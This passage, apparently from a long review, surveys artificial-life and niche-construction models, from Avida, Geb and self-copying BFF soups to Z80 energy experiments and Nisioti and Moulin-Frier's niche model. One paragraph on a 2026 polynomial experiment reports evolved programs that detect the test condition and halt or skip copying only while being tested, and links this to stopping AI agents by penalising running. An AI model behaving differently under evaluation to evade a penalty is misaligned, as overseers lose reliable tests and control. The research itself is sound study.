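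Chow also started populations from programs that could already perform all nine functions. Their descendants lost some of these abilities and specialised, and the number of species again peaked at intermediate inflows. So species coexisted in the original runs not only because the ancestor could perform none of the functions.

A world supplied with only one resource can support several species if organisms turn that resource into others. Chow mentions experiments in which *E. coli*, fed a single sugar, split into types that live on each other's waste. Adami proposed an Avida version in which performing AND turns resource A into B, NOR turns B into C, and XOR turns C back into A. He expected this to produce either a program that performs all three functions or colonies of specialists that rely on one another's products. The number of niches in such a world depends partly on what the organisms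 do to their surroundings.

### A stable number of species, with changing members

New species could still displace coexisting ones in these experiments. Chow and colleagues sometimes saw a new species eliminate two established ones at once, after which the number of species often recovered.

Olson, Mirmomeni and colleagues (2013), in *Evolved digital ecosystems*, studied the turnover over a longer period. They repeated the setup with an inflow of 10, running 100 populations for a million updates each, and found an average of 3.55 species. In other sets of 100 runs, they killed programs at random halfway through, leaving between one and 500 survivors depending on the set. By the end, none of these sets differed significantly from the undisturbed runs in average number of species, even when only one program had survived.

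The new communities used the resources in much the same proportions as the undisturbed ones, but their species divided the work differently than those in the destroyed communities had. The difference was about as large as the change that would have built up without a disaster. Olson and colleagues call this a dynamic steady state. The supply of resources determines roughly how many species can live together, but any one of them can still die out.

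The resources recover quickly. In Chow's experiments, 1% of each resource drained away per update, so with 10 units flowing in per update and no programs using it, a resource would settle at about 1,000 units. Programs keep the level lower by consuming it. If they all stopped, half the gap would close in about 69 updates, a small fraction of a 400,000-update run. This is the decay equation from the beginning of the report with $k = 0.01$. The changes Avida programs make to their environment allow them to coexist, but those changes cannot accumulate for long.

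### Geb: a world made of other agents

Alastair Channon designed Geb in the late 1990s to test whether evolution could keep producing new behaviour without tasks set by an experimenter. Its agents live on a grid that wraps around at the edges, with at most one agent in each square. Each agent has a neural network, grown from its genes by developmental rules, that controls whether the agent turns, moves forward, reproduces or attacks the agent in front of it. Genes spread if the agents that carry them reproduce and avoid being killed.

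Channon describes Geb's agents as actively processing and transforming their environment. That environment consists almost entirely of other agents, whose networks send signals to each agent's network. When a new way of attacking or avoiding attack spreads, it changes the surroundings of every nearby agent, much as a new parasite changed conditions in Tierra. The agents do not build anything, though, and the grid stays the same.

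### How activity statistics measure continuing novelty

Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed a way to test whether evolution in such a world keeps producing adaptations. The method follows "components", which may be genes, genotypes or whole species. Channon used genes. Each component $i$ has a counter that goes up by one whenever a regular snapshot of the population contains it:

$$a_i(t) = \sum_{\tau \le t} \Delta_i(\tau),$$

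where $\Delta_i(\tau)$ is 1 if the component is present at time $\tau$ and 0 if it isn't. The idea is that selection tends to remove harmful components, so one that persists for a long time is probably useful.

The test combines three statistics. Diversity $D(t)$ is the number of different components present. Mean activity is the average of their counters,

$$\bar A(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_i a_i(t),$$

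where the sum covers only components still in the population. New activity covers the components whose counters have recently become high enough to suggest that selection is keeping them:

$$A_{\text{new}}(t) = \frac{1}{D(t)} \sum_{i:\; a_0 \le a_i(t) \le a_1} a_i(t).$$

Bedau and colleagues classify evolution as unbounded if new activity stays above zero and total activity, $D\bar A$, keeps growing. Both conditions are needed because the total can grow without any new adaptations, since a single gene that never disappears adds a point at every snapshot. A world could also keep replacing old adaptations with new ones and never hold more of them, which would keep new activity above zero.

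A useless gene may also survive for many snapshots by luck, because the population is large or because the gene sits in the same genome as a useful one. A neutral shadow run shows how much persistence to expect without selection. When an agent is born in the real world, a randomly chosen parent reproduces in the shadow, and when an agent dies, a randomly chosen one dies there too. Mutations occur at the same rate in both. The shadow therefore has the same population size and turnover but no adaptation. If genes in the shadow almost never reach a count of 50, a gene that passes 50 in the real world is probably there because it helps, and the researchers can place the band from $a_0$ to $a_1$ around that value.

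Bedau and colleagues found unbounded activity in the fossil record but not in the artificial worlds they examined with this test. Geb was the first artificial world to pass it. Channon then looked for flaws in the test. Over a long run, the shadow drifts so far from the real population that subtracting one from the other no longer isolates the effect of selection. Channon therefore reset the shadow at intervals to match the real population and compared the two gene by gene. In 2006 he reported that Geb also passed this stricter version.

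"Unbounded" is still an extrapolation from finite runs. A curve that rises throughout a run may flatten later, and the grid can hold only a limited number of agents, each with a limited number of genes. The statistics also do not measure how complex the adaptations are, and activity can continue while complexity stalls, as happened in Sharma's *Genesis*.

### Why new adaptations need not mean a changing environment

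Activity counters measure what persists in the agents but not the world around them. In Geb, new genes can keep spreading through even the longest runs anyone has done, while the grid stays as bare as it was at the start and an agent's effect on its neighbours lasts only while the agent is there.

Geb's result therefore supports the claim that competition between agents can keep producing adaptations. It provides no evidence that agents progressively rebuild their surroundings.

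### Why many worlds level off

In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) describe the usual outcome in artificial life as a burst of novelty followed by a plateau and cite Tierra and Avida as examples, but they did not measure this themselves. Whether a plateau appears depends on what one measures. In the runs by Olson and colleagues, the number of species stayed level while the species themselves continued to change.

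Hu and Rong argue that evolution stalls in Tierra and Avida because their worlds are closed. They compare these worlds to isolated physical systems, in which disorder tends to increase, and contrast them with the Earth, which receives energy from the sun. The comparison is loose, because Avida programs receive a steady supply of processor time and often other resources, though no new kinds of input. Geb is just as isolated, yet it passed the activity test. Hu and Rong studied an open system, in which AI agents had to earn money in real cryptocurrency markets before they could reproduce. Its second to fifth generations produced 13 agents, but by May 2025 only the original agent was still running. One failed lineage doesn't refute their explanation, but it shows that an open environment can also end evolution.

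Taylor, in *Redrawing the Boundary between Organism and Environment*, blames an inert environment and a fixed list of ways to interact with it. A Tierran program can in principle compute anything, but it can act on its surroundings only through the few operations Ray provided. Taylor built an alternative, EvoCA, in which genomes alter the cells of a cellular automaton and the resulting patterns determine how likely each genome is to reproduce or die. In one run, he scattered 100 random genomes over a 100-by-100 grid. After about 10,000 steps, a striped pattern appeared that could repair itself when disturbed. Over the next 20,000 steps it spread across the whole grid, as the genomes that produced it outcompeted the rest.

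Agents restructured their environment more clearly in this run than in anything from Avida or Geb, and displacement accompanied the restructuring. But the process ended in one self-maintaining pattern, so a responsive environment did not by itself produce endless novelty. Taylor offered the run as an illustration and hard-wired which local patterns favoured reproduction, so richer rules might have produced a different outcome.

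The 2007 paper *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* argues that complexity cannot keep growing if evolution is only a climb across a fixed landscape of better and worse designs. Its model, a simple ecosystem of predators and prey, produces open-ended growth in complexity. Chow and colleagues left predators and parasites out of their Avida runs, so the plateau they found isn't evidence against this explanation.

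Richard Lenski told O'Neill that his *E. coli* populations were still changing in major ways after more than 30,000 generations in constant conditions, which is a reason to doubt that a constant environment must stop evolution. But bacteria have far more chemistry to work with than an Avida program has instructions, so they may just take longer to run out of improvements.

Worlds may also level off because they are small. Channon tested this in Geb in 2019 by raising two limits, the size of the world and the number of neurons allowed per agent. The complexity of the most complex agents approached a ceiling when he raised only one limit, but kept increasing when he raised both, over runs of up to billions of reproductions. It increased only with the logarithm of the limits, so each doubling of both added about the same amount of complexity. Ten such additions would require limits about 1,000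 times as high.

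## Self-copying programs that arise from random code

Tierra, Avida and Geb all start with agents that can already reproduce, such as the ancestor Ray wrote by hand for Tierra. These worlds can show what self-copying agents do to one another, but not how likely such agents are to appear. *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) started with random bytes instead, to see whether self-copying programs would arise.

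### How the soup works

The "primordial soup" starts with 131,072 ($2^{17}$) programs of 64 random bytes each. In every epoch, the simulator pairs programs at random and joins each pair into one 128-byte tape. It runs the tape as a single program, then cuts it in half and returns both halves to the soup, including any changes made during the run. It also applies random mutations at a low default rate of 0.024%. The simulator doesn't use a fitness score to select programs, and the number of programs stays constant.

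The programs are written in BFF, a variant of the minimal language Brainfuck. Only ten of the 256 byte values are instructions, so a random program contains two or three instructions on average. Four instructions move two "heads" left or right along the tape, two copy a byte from one head's position to the other's, two add or subtract one from a byte, and two mark the start and end of a loop. Code and data share the tape, so a program can rewrite itself and its partner.

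One replicator that arose in the soup consists mainly of a short loop that moves the write head one place to the left, copies the byte under the read head to that place, and moves the read head one place to the right. Both heads start at the beginning of the tape, and a head that moves left from there reappears at the far end. The loop therefore fills the partner's half from back to front, which reverses the order of the bytes. Because the replicator is a palindrome, the reversed copy is identical to the original.

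Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write the result like a chemical reaction:

$$S + F \rightarrow 2S.$$

Here $S$ is the replicator and $F$, for "food", is whatever program it was joined to. Unlike Tierra's soup, the BFF soup never has free memory, so every successful copy destroys another program, even though nothing in the replicator's code is aimed at rivals.

### What the controls rule out

With 131,072 programs to watch, the researchers needed an automatic sign that a replicator had taken over. They used a measure called high-order entropy,

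$$H(x) - \frac{K(x)}{n},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the soup's individual bytes, $K$ is the length of the shortest description of the whole soup, and $n$ is the number of bytes. Nobody can compute $K$ exactly, so they substituted the soup's size after compression. Random bytes have an entropy of 8 bits each and do not compress, so the measure is close to zero. If copies of one program fill the soup, it compresses to almost nothing and the measure approaches $H$.

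They then compared four kinds of run, with 1,000 runs of each:

| Starting soup | Length in epochs | Mutation and pairing | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16,000 | Normal | About 40% |
| Random | 16,000 | No mutation, fixed sequence of pairings | About 50% |
| Random | 128 | Normal | 3 in 1,000 |
| Random, plus one hand-written replicator | 128 | Normal | 22% |

The second row shows that takeovers don't depend on mutation. The short runs test whether the random starting soup already contained replicators. Three takeovers in 1,000 runs suggest that it seldom did, although the planted replicators show that a working one often fails to take over. Its partner's code can destroy it when it is the second program in a pair, or a mutation may break it. If every replicator has a 22% chance of taking over, three takeovers imply that about 14 soups in 1,000 had one at the start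 or produced one soon afterwards.

Run length could explain most of the difference between 3 in 1,000 and 40%, because the long runs lasted 125 times as many epochs. A constant 0.3% chance of takeover in every 128 epochs would add up to about 31% over 16,000 epochs. The comparison therefore gives little reason to think that a soup becomes better at producing replicators as it ages.

### Finding a replicator and spreading it

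Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs modify themselves and one another. Two members of that team later worked on a study that revised this conclusion, *BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026). The researchers built a detector that could identify a single replicator before it spread. It runs a program next to random noise, pairs the resulting copy with fresh noise, and continues this way for five generations in several parallel branches. A program counts as a replicator if at least 48 of its 64 bytes reliably survive.

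When programs interacted as usual, the first replicator appeared after about 5 million programs on average, counting both programs again after every interaction. Drawing programs completely at random took about 29 million, roughly six times as many. At that rate, about one in 220 random soups of 131,072 programs would contain a replicator, although the dialects of BFF differed slightly.

Sampling from a better mix of bytes found a replicator sooner. When half the bytes were instructions, one turned up after 450,000 programs. Favouring the value 64 as well reduced this to 94,000, because that value makes it easier for the two heads to start exactly one program's length apart. Randomly changing one byte in 200 at each step also worked better with this mix, finding a replicator after 1.9 million programs, compared with 950 million when the new bytes were drawn evenly from all 256 values.

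The comparison puts the soup at a slight disadvantage, since Knierim and colleagues knew which bytes were instructions when they chose the best mix. They also measured the mix that interactions in the soup produce shortly before a takeover, and sampling from it took 1.7 million programs. Interaction therefore seems to enrich the soup with useful bytes, but it isn't an especially powerful way to search for replicators.

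A program can take over only if programs interact, because isolated programs can't overwrite one another. Knierim and colleagues also cancelled any interaction that joined pieces of copied code beyond a set level of complexity. Replicators still appeared, somewhat more slowly under the strictest of these limits, but they no longer took over the soup. Random change can produce a program able to displace others, but that program displaces them only if it can overwrite them often enough.

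### How fast a replicator spreads

In a fully mixed soup, a replicator is paired with at most one other program per epoch, so the number of copies can at most double. Growing from one copy to half of a soup of $n$ programs therefore takes at least $\log_2(n/2)$ epochs, which is 16 for 131,072 programs. Growth is slower in practice because a replicator is guaranteed to run only when it comes first in the pair. If it copies itself in half its pairings and survives the rest, the population grows by half each epoch and needs about 27 epochs. Both times are very short compared with a run of 16,000 epochs.

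Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also placed 32,400 programs on a grid of 240 by 135 and let each one interact only with programs up to two cells away in each direction. A replicator that starts in the middle needs at least 60 epochs to reach the far sides, while a mixed soup of the same size could be half full of its copies after 14. Doubling both sides of the grid would double the time needed to cross it, but the fourfold increase in programs would add only two epochs to the minimum for a mixed soup.

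When a replicator spreads more slowly, others have time to arise and compete with it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that several variants can coexist on a grid, so how far an agent can reach may affect which variants survive, as well as how long one takes to displace another.

### Where copying never starts or dies out

SUBLEQ is a language with a single instruction, which subtracts one number from another and jumps if the result is zero or less. Although the language can express any computation, random SUBLEQ soups stayed almost completely random through billions of executions, and no replicator appeared. SUBLEQ can sustain replicators, however, because when the researchers planted one, it often took over quickly.

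SUBLEQ probably produced no replicators because even its shortest ones are too long to arise easily by chance. The shortest that the researchers could write was 60 bytes long. They also designed a variant of the language in which 25 bytes were enough, but it produced no replicators either. Replicators can be rare even among much shorter programs. *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) reports an exhaustive search of short Avida programs that found none among the roughly 8 billion programs of seven instructions and 914 among the 209 billion of eight, or about one in 229 million. A longer minimum length can make replicators far rarer, though the exact odds depend on how many different programs can copy themselves.

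A system that can run any computation can't necessarily support replicators. Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) prove this in *Self-replication and Computational Universality* by constructing a cellular automaton that can simulate any computer but can't support non-trivial self-replication. Its computing elements halt when they enter territory that another element has marked, so none can recruit or build others. They also point out that a replicator in a program soup only has to copy its own description, because the interpreter that runs the code supplies everything else.

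In *Core-Evolution*, Rasmussen, Feldberg and colleagues (1989) described Coreworld, a system that ran Core War's instruction set in a circular memory where copying sometimes introduced errors and each location received a limited supply of computing resources. They found that programs designed by people were too brittle to survive there. In some runs they placed an eight-instruction replicator in memory at the start, and it multiplied until errors broke its copies.

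Some of the broken copies became loops that copied one instruction over and over, gradually overwriting the memory around them. In several runs, the altered mixture of instructions then produced a structure made mostly of MOV, which copies an instruction, and SPL, which starts a second point of execution. MOV spread both instructions and SPL kept them running, so damage to any single part had little effect. In one run, after about 100,000 updates, two such structures had put more than 800 copies of each instruction into a memory of 3,584 locations. When instructions could reach across the whole memory, the mixture of MOV and SPL filled almost all of it.

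This comes closer to ecological inheritance than anything in the BFF soup, because the planted replicators left behind conditions in which a different kind of structure could grow. But the same process could also leave a world mostly inactive. One run ended with 1,323 copies of an addition instruction and only 78 of the 220 possible points of execution still active. Rasmussen and colleagues associate such collapses with the near-extinction of MOV, without which little in the memory can change. Even the successful runs settled into a stable state after three major transitions.

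### What happens after a takeover

Replicators that take over a BFF soup can later be replaced. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues traced one run byte by byte and found that its first replicator, which appeared around epoch 2,355, could not tolerate zeros, the value that ends a BFF loop. A period of "zero-poisoning" followed, and then a new family of replicators took over.

Competition lasted longer in a version of Forth, a language that stores its working values in a stack. A single byte of this Forth can copy itself, and replicators took over almost every run within 1,000 epochs. On a grid, one replicator spread across the whole space, and its descendants then diverged. After 20,000 steps, several slightly different replicators were still competing, and none dominated.

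In experiments with programs for the Z80, a real 8-bit processor, the first replicators to take over copied themselves by pushing values onto a stack, and several variants usually coexisted. Later replicators displaced them with a better way of copying, an instruction that copies a whole block of memory. The researchers present these later changes as anecdotal and did not measure how long such changes continue.

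### Limited energy and stealing

Programs in the BFF soup don't need energy to run. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) gave each of 16,384 random Z80 programs 24 units of energy per epoch, and each instruction used one unit. Both programs in a pair run at the same time, and the one with more energy is more likely to execute the next instruction. They also added a STEAL instruction that takes energy from the partner but loses a fifth of it in the transfer.

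An efficient replicator needs about 11 instructions, so it gains 13 units from an encounter in which neither program steals. Suppose a theft takes 16 units. If only one program steals, it gains 25.8 units and the other loses 3. If both steal, each gains 9.8. A program therefore gains more by stealing whatever the other does, although both gain more when neither steals than when both do.

Stealing nevertheless remained uncommon, even when programs met at random and had no memory of earlier encounters. Jha and colleagues explain that thieves drain the energy they need to finish copying themselves, while programs that don't steal build up reserves and run faster in later encounters. In a separate test that made STEAL easier to evolve, the average share of thieves ranged from 7.5% to 31.3%, depending on how much a theft took. Reducing the energy lost in each theft made no clear difference to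 the share of thieves.

A simpler model suggests that the outcome depends partly on how reproduction works, which the Z80 programs could change for themselves. In that model, thieves took over when energy after the encounter decided which program reproduced, and honest programs took over when energy before the encounter decided it.

Jha and colleagues call programs that don't steal cooperative, but acknowledge that these programs still do harm, because they reproduce by overwriting others. Scarce energy discouraged stealing but did not stop the overwriting.

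The distribution of energy also affected how far replicators spread. On grids where some areas received much more energy than others, efficient replicators evolved in the high-energy areas and later spread into the low-energy ones. When energy was distributed just as unevenly but programs interacted with others from anywhere in the population, they remained simple and had little energy.

### When programs have to solve problems as well

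In an experiment published in July 2026, researchers gave Z80 soups arithmetic to do. They started with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each, on a grid divided into 32 niches. Each niche had its own polynomial, such as $2n$, $n^2+n$ or $n^3$. Before a program could start an interaction with another, the simulator tested it on three inputs. A program that passed got to interact with probability

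$$p = 1 - C\,\frac{k}{512},$$

where $k$ is the average number of steps it ran in the test, 512 is the maximum, and $C$ sets the cost of running. A program that failed interacted with probability 0.3, however long it ran. No built-in operation copied programs, so copying had to evolve too.

Copying and problem-solving evolved together. Most runs solved the 18 linear tasks, about 50% to 60% solved each quadratic one, and 4% to 7% solved each cubic one. Some early replicators repeated a two-byte pattern across the whole program, which left no room for arithmetic. The need to solve problems sped up their replacement by compact block-copying code. Even compact copying code made the tasks harder to solve, though. In a control where the simulator did the copying, programs solved the quadratic tasks in more than 96% of runs and the cubic ones in 21% to 31%.

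Without contact between niches, populations solved nothing beyond linear tasks. In the standard setup, 5% of partners came from anywhere in the population instead of the immediate neighbourhood, so code that solved an easy polynomial could reach a niche with a harder one. When half the partners came from anywhere, populations solved fewer of the hard tasks than at 5%. Giving a single task the entire grid, 32 times the space of one niche, didn't help, and those isolated populations solved at most 15 of the simplest tasks.

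These niches differ from the ones that organisms construct because the researchers permanently assigned each polynomial to a region. Programs altered their neighbours' code but could not change these assignments.

Programs evolved to halt early because running for more steps made them less likely to interact. At the usual penalty of $C = 0.3$, a program that passed the test and ran to the limit interacted with probability 0.7. One evolved program copied its nine working bytes, computed $n+1$ and halted after 15 steps, which gave it a probability of 0.99. As the researchers raised $C$ from 0 to 0.7, programs ran for fewer steps on average but were just as likely to find solutions.

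Selection favoured halting early because it gave these programs more interactions, and each interaction was a chance to overwrite a neighbour. Halting ended only the current run, and the simulator could run the same program again in the next epoch.

In a minority of runs, programs evolved to halt only during the test. The simulator put the task's input in one of the processor's registers, so the register was nonzero in 15 of 16 cases. It always contained zero during interactions, when programs weren't penalized for running. Some programs checked the register and halted only if it was nonzero, which complicates any plan to make AI agents stop by penalizing them for running. In other lineages, programs used the same register to skip their copying code during the test, which saved 32 to 46 steps, and ran it in full when they had a partner to overwrite.

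## Models in which organisms change their own habitat

In some models, organisms raise or lower a variable that represents their habitat and pass it on to their descendants, whereas programs in the polynomial experiment could not change their niches.

Laland, Odling-Smee and Feldman (1999), in *Evolutionary consequences of niche construction and their implications for ecology*, modelled a population with two genes and one resource. The first gene affects how much its carriers add to the resource or take from it, and the resource also renews and runs down by itself. The second gene's effect on fitness depends on the amount of the resource. Carriers of the first gene can therefore change which version of the second gene does best.

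An invented example shows how this can favour a gene that would otherwise be harmful. Suppose that one version of the second gene lowers its carriers' fitness by 2% but also adds $0.1(R-0.5)$, where $R$ is the resource level between 0 and 1. The version is beneficial overall only when $R$ is above 0.7. Selection removes it if $R$ settles at 0.5 on its own, but it spreads if carriers of the first gene hold $R$ at 0.8, where the added fitness is 3%. Laland and colleagues found that otherwise harmful versions could spread to the whole population. Niche construction could also preserve variety that would otherwise disappear, or eliminate variety that would otherwise last, and even small amounts of it could make a difference.

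Han and Hui (2014), in *Niche Construction on Environmental Gradients*, put a version of this model on a grid where the resource renewed faster towards the top. Although the renewal rate changed smoothly, the genotypes formed two or three bands with sharp boundaries. Stronger niche construction could turn two bands into three. But bands also formed without any niche construction, and no clear pattern formed on a uniform grid, so the gradient caused much of the banding.

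### Who gets the benefit of a better habitat

A gene that improves the habitat also helps neighbours that lack it. *Diversity, Dilemmas, and Monopolies of Niche Construction* (Krakauer, Page and Erwin, 2009) examines whether organisms that put effort into a shared habitat can survive competition. In the model, each type puts a fraction $c$ of its effort into the habitat and the remaining $1-c$ into reproduction. A population of one type does best when $c$ is about 0.5. When two types share the habitat, both benefit from it, but the type with the lower $c$ reproduces more and eventually eliminates the other. The surviving type then loses the part of the habitat that the other maintained. Krakauer and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons. Types that do more of the building can persist if they monopolise what they build, either by living close to it or by being better at using it.

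Wetherington and Keymer (2020), in *Expansion, Exploitation and Extinction*, tested how much closeness matters. In their model, each patch of a 256-by-256 grid is occupied, vacant or destroyed. Every patch risks destruction at a rate $e$, and only the occupants of other patches can repair it. Repairing costs them some of their ability to colonise vacant patches. If one ignores where the patches are, the usable share of the landscape settles at

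$$s = \frac{cp}{cp + e},$$

where $p$ is the occupied share. Half the landscape is usable when the total repair effort $cp$ equals the rate of destruction. A smaller population repairs less, which leaves it less habitat and may shrink it further.

Populations that repaired patches over a wider area expanded faster but were less resilient. When destruction became too frequent, they collapsed suddenly instead of dwindling. Ecologists sometimes use clustering of the survivors as an early warning of collapse, but the clustering disappeared in these cases.

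Wetherington and Keymer then added exploiters, which colonise without repairing anything. Builders had the advantage when they repaired only adjacent patches, because they were best placed to move in afterwards. When repairs reached further, the exploiters had the advantage, and in some cases they drove the builders extinct and the whole habitat collapsed. Displacing the organisms that maintain a change to the environment can therefore reverse that change.

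### When neighbours disturb one another's environment

Models with a fixed set of genes cannot show whether organisms become more complex as they alter their surroundings. Taylor (2004), in *Niche Construction and the Evolution of Complexity*, therefore let genomes grow. Each patch of a 50-by-50 grid has 100 attributes, which stand for conditions such as temperature and humidity. An organism is sensitive to 20 of them, and its genes determine the value it prefers for each. Its fitness is

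$$f = 1 - \frac{1}{20}\sum_x |E_x - P_x|,$$

where $E_x$ is the actual value of attribute $x$, $P_x$ is the preferred value, and the sum covers the 20 attributes. Additional genes allow a more intricate set of preferences. Each organism also disturbs some attributes of its own patch and the surrounding ones, so the arrival of a new species changes what its neighbours have to match.

Taylor ran each version of the experiment five times. In the standard version, organisms started with one gene and averaged 14 to 15 after 5,000 steps, or about 1,667 generations. When organisms could not disturb their surroundings, the average stayed at about 1.8. In another control, the environment was complicated from the start but organisms could not change it. The average rose to about 7 genes and then tended to level off. Complicated surroundings were therefore enough to favour longer genomes, but genomes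 grew longer still when the organisms created the complications themselves.

When Taylor allowed organisms to disturb any number of attributes, genomes grew more slowly and reached only about 7 or 8 genes. Taylor had expected something like this, because a single new species could now devastate its neighbours' environment. In a version where well-adapted organisms also lived longer, the average number of genes fluctuated widely. Taylor suspects that more species had come to depend on each long-lived one, so its extinction did more damage.

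The growth in complexity also depended on a rule that protected long genomes. Taylor divided the mutation rate per gene by the number of genes, so about 95% of genomes of any length avoided this kind of mutation. At a fixed rate of 5% per gene, only 46% of 15-gene genomes would avoid it. Without the adjustment, genomes soon became too long to copy reliably. Even with it, growth seemed to be slowing in a couple of runs.

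In Taylor's model, an organism's effects on its habitat end when it dies, because at every step the simulator recalculates each patch from the patch's original state and the organisms now living nearby. As in Geb, the changing part of the environment consists of other organisms, so the experiment doesn't show whether changes to a habitat can build up over generations.

### A row of niches with inherited changes

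Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Dynamics of niche construction in adaptable populations evolving in diverse environments*, built a model with ecological inheritance. Its world is a row of $N$ niches, numbered from south to north, with niche 0 near the middle. A single number, $e$, describes the state of each niche. It has a natural part, which rises by 0.01 from one niche to the next, and a part $b$ that the agents have built:

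$$b_n^g = \gamma\, b_n^{g-1} + \sum_k a_k, \qquad e_n^g = 0.6 + 0.01n + b_n^g.$$

Here $n$ is the niche, $g$ is the generation, and $a_k$ is the amount that agent $k$ adds if it reproduces there. The factor $\gamma$ is the share of the built part that survives into the next generation. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier set it to 0.5 in all their simulations, so half of every change disappears each generation unless agents renew it.

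The state of a niche determines how many agents it can hold, which is $1{,}000e/N$. It also affects how well each agent does there, depending on four genes:

- The first gene sets the state the agent prefers, $\mu$.
- The second sets its plasticity, $\sigma$, which determines how far the state can be from $\mu$ before the agent suffers badly.
- The third sets the mutation rate of the first three genes, which Nisioti and Moulin-Frier call evolvability.
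- The fourth sets $a$, the amount by which the agent changes a niche. It can be positive or negative, up to a limit of $N/5{,}000$ in either direction.

An agent can survive in any niche whose state is within $2\sigma$ of its preferred state, $\mu$. Its fitness there is the height of a bell curve centred on $\mu$ with width $\sigma$. Doubling $\sigma$ halves the height of the peak, so a more plastic agent can live in more niches but is less fit than a specialist in the specialist's preferred niche.

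Negative niche construction lowers the state of a niche and therefore the number of agents it can support. A worse habitat can still help the agents that degrade it by keeping out competitors. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier give the example of pines that spread their needles, which makes fires more likely and harms competing species that are less fire-resistant.

The experiments compared two ways of choosing which agents reproduce. Under global selection, all agents compete on their average fitness across the niches where they can survive, until the whole world is full. Under local selection, agents compete separately within each niche until that niche is full, so an agent that can survive in several niches has several chances to reproduce.

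### How decay limits construction

One can use these equations to work out how far construction could go. The following calculation is a simplification. It assumes that there is one niche, that it is always full, and that the agents can tolerate any change. It also assumes that every agent adds 0.0002 per generation, the maximum with one niche. A habitat of quality $e = 0.6 + b$ then holds $1{,}000e$ agents, which together add $0.2e$:

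$$b_{\text{next}} = \gamma b + 0.2(0.6 + b).$$

The built part stops changing when $b_{\text{next}} = b$, which gives

$$b^* = \frac{0.12}{0.8 - \gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.5$, $b$ settles at 0.4. The habitat then has a quality of 1 and holds 1,000 agents, which together add 0.2 to $b$ each generation, as much as decay removes. If the habitat starts untouched, $b$ rises to 0.12, 0.204 and about 0.263 over the first three generations, and the gap to 0.4 shrinks by 30% each generation.

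| Share of change surviving each generation ($\gamma$) | Built part settles at | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 1,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 1,200 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1,800 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 3,000 |
| 0.8 or more | No equilibrium below the population cap | 5,000 |

The built part grows faster than the decay rate alone would suggest, because a better habitat holds more builders. Each additional unit of quality supports enough agents to add 0.2 per generation. If decay removes no more than 0.2 of that unit, nothing in the habitat stops the growth. The population then grows until it reaches 5,000, where Nisioti and Moulin-Frier remove agents at random to limit computation. This cap already begins to matter at a $\gamma$ of about 0.773, where the calculated equilibrium is exactly 5,000 agents.

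Once the population reaches the cap, its members can add at most 1 unit per generation, so $b$ levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 5 when $\gamma$ is 0.8 and 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9.

The value of 0.8 depends on the assumptions. In the full model, only agents that reproduce change their niche. If half of those agents changed theirs, $b$ would settle at 0.15 when $\gamma$ is 0.5, and the threshold would rise to 0.9.

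If every agent instead subtracts 0.0002, the built part settles at $-0.12/(1.2-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.5$ this is about $-0.17$, which leaves room for roughly 429 agents. A worse habitat supports fewer agents to damage it, so the damage slows. But without decay, the habitat's quality would fall by 20% each generation until no agents could live there. Decay limits what builders can achieve, and it also lets a damaged habitat recover.

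Nisioti and Moulin-Frier attribute the fact that construction stays bounded, despite having no explicit penalty, to the population regulating itself. In a single niche, their rules guarantee a bound even without self-regulation. At most 5,000 agents can each change the state by 0.0002, so with $\gamma$ at 0.5 the built part always stays between $-2$ and $2$. Self-regulation may matter more in worlds with many niches, where each agent can change a niche by more.

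Modellers often make inherited environmental changes decay, as in JaxLife, a simulated world where altered terrain gradually wears away. *Niche construction in quantitative traits* (2022) describes this decay by weighting past generations, so that a contribution made $\tau$ generations ago counts $\mu^\tau$ times as much as a current one, where $\mu$ is a fraction. It also mentions weighting every generation equally, which means old changes never fade.

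In *Enhancing Creativity with Niche Construction* (McCormack, 2010), agents wander over a blank canvas, drawing a line of ink behind them, and die if they cross an existing line. Early agents often enclose large areas that only their descendants can fill. Because the ink never fades, the agents have less and less room, and eventually the whole population dies.

McCormack then gave each agent a gene for the density of ink it prefers. Agents reproduce more and survive better where the density suits them, so parents can create conditions that also suit their children. Preferences shifted towards denser areas as the canvas filled up. Ink density within a drawing varied about 4.3 times as much in 20 drawings made with the gene as in 20 made without it. The populations still died out. The agents had adapted to a crowded canvas, but they needed some empty space to draw in.

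### Why having somewhere else to go helps

The decay calculation assumed that agents can tolerate any change they make to their habitat. In the full model, they can kill themselves by changing it too fast. Suppose agents prefer a state of 0.6 and have a plasticity of 0.05, so they can survive between 0.5 and 0.7. If the 600 agents in a full niche add the maximum amount, the state rises to 0.72 in one generation. The niche then has room for 720 agents, but agents that still prefer 0.6 can't live there.

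With a single niche, all ten of Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's populations went extinct, five through positive niche construction and five through negative. In the run they describe, the agents kept raising the state of the niche, and the population responded by shifting its preference, becoming more plastic and keeping a high mutation rate. It died out around generation 250 after many booms and busts.

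Fewer populations died out in worlds with more niches: four of ten with 20 niches, three of ten with 50, and two of ten with 100. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier's own counts contradict the claim in their discussion that populations go extinct "only when the environment has a single niche". One of the runs they describe in detail also contradicts it, ending in extinction in a world with 100 niches.

The counts do support the weaker claim that having several niches helps. If the risk were the same with one niche as with 20, a difference as large as ten against four would arise by chance only about 1% of the time. The evidence that 100 niches are safer than 20 is much weaker, because a difference as large as four against two would arise by chance about 63% of the time.

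Nisioti and Moulin-Frier attribute the benefit to movement. In a world with many niches, agents spread out and often leave a niche together. The changes they made to it then decay, with only about 3% left after five generations. In a world with only one niche, agents cannot leave, so each generation's changes add to what remains of earlier ones.

These worlds also differed in how large mutations were relative to the most an agent could change a niche. An agent can change a niche by at most 0.0002 when there is one niche and by 0.02 when there are 100, but mutations to the construction gene are the same size in both. With one niche, a typical mutation is at least as large as the limit, so a builder's offspring could easily lower the state of the niche instead of raising it. This may have made single-niche populations less stable, regardless of their having no other niche to move to. A comparison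 with mutations scaled to the limit would help to separate the two explanations.

### A geographic arms race

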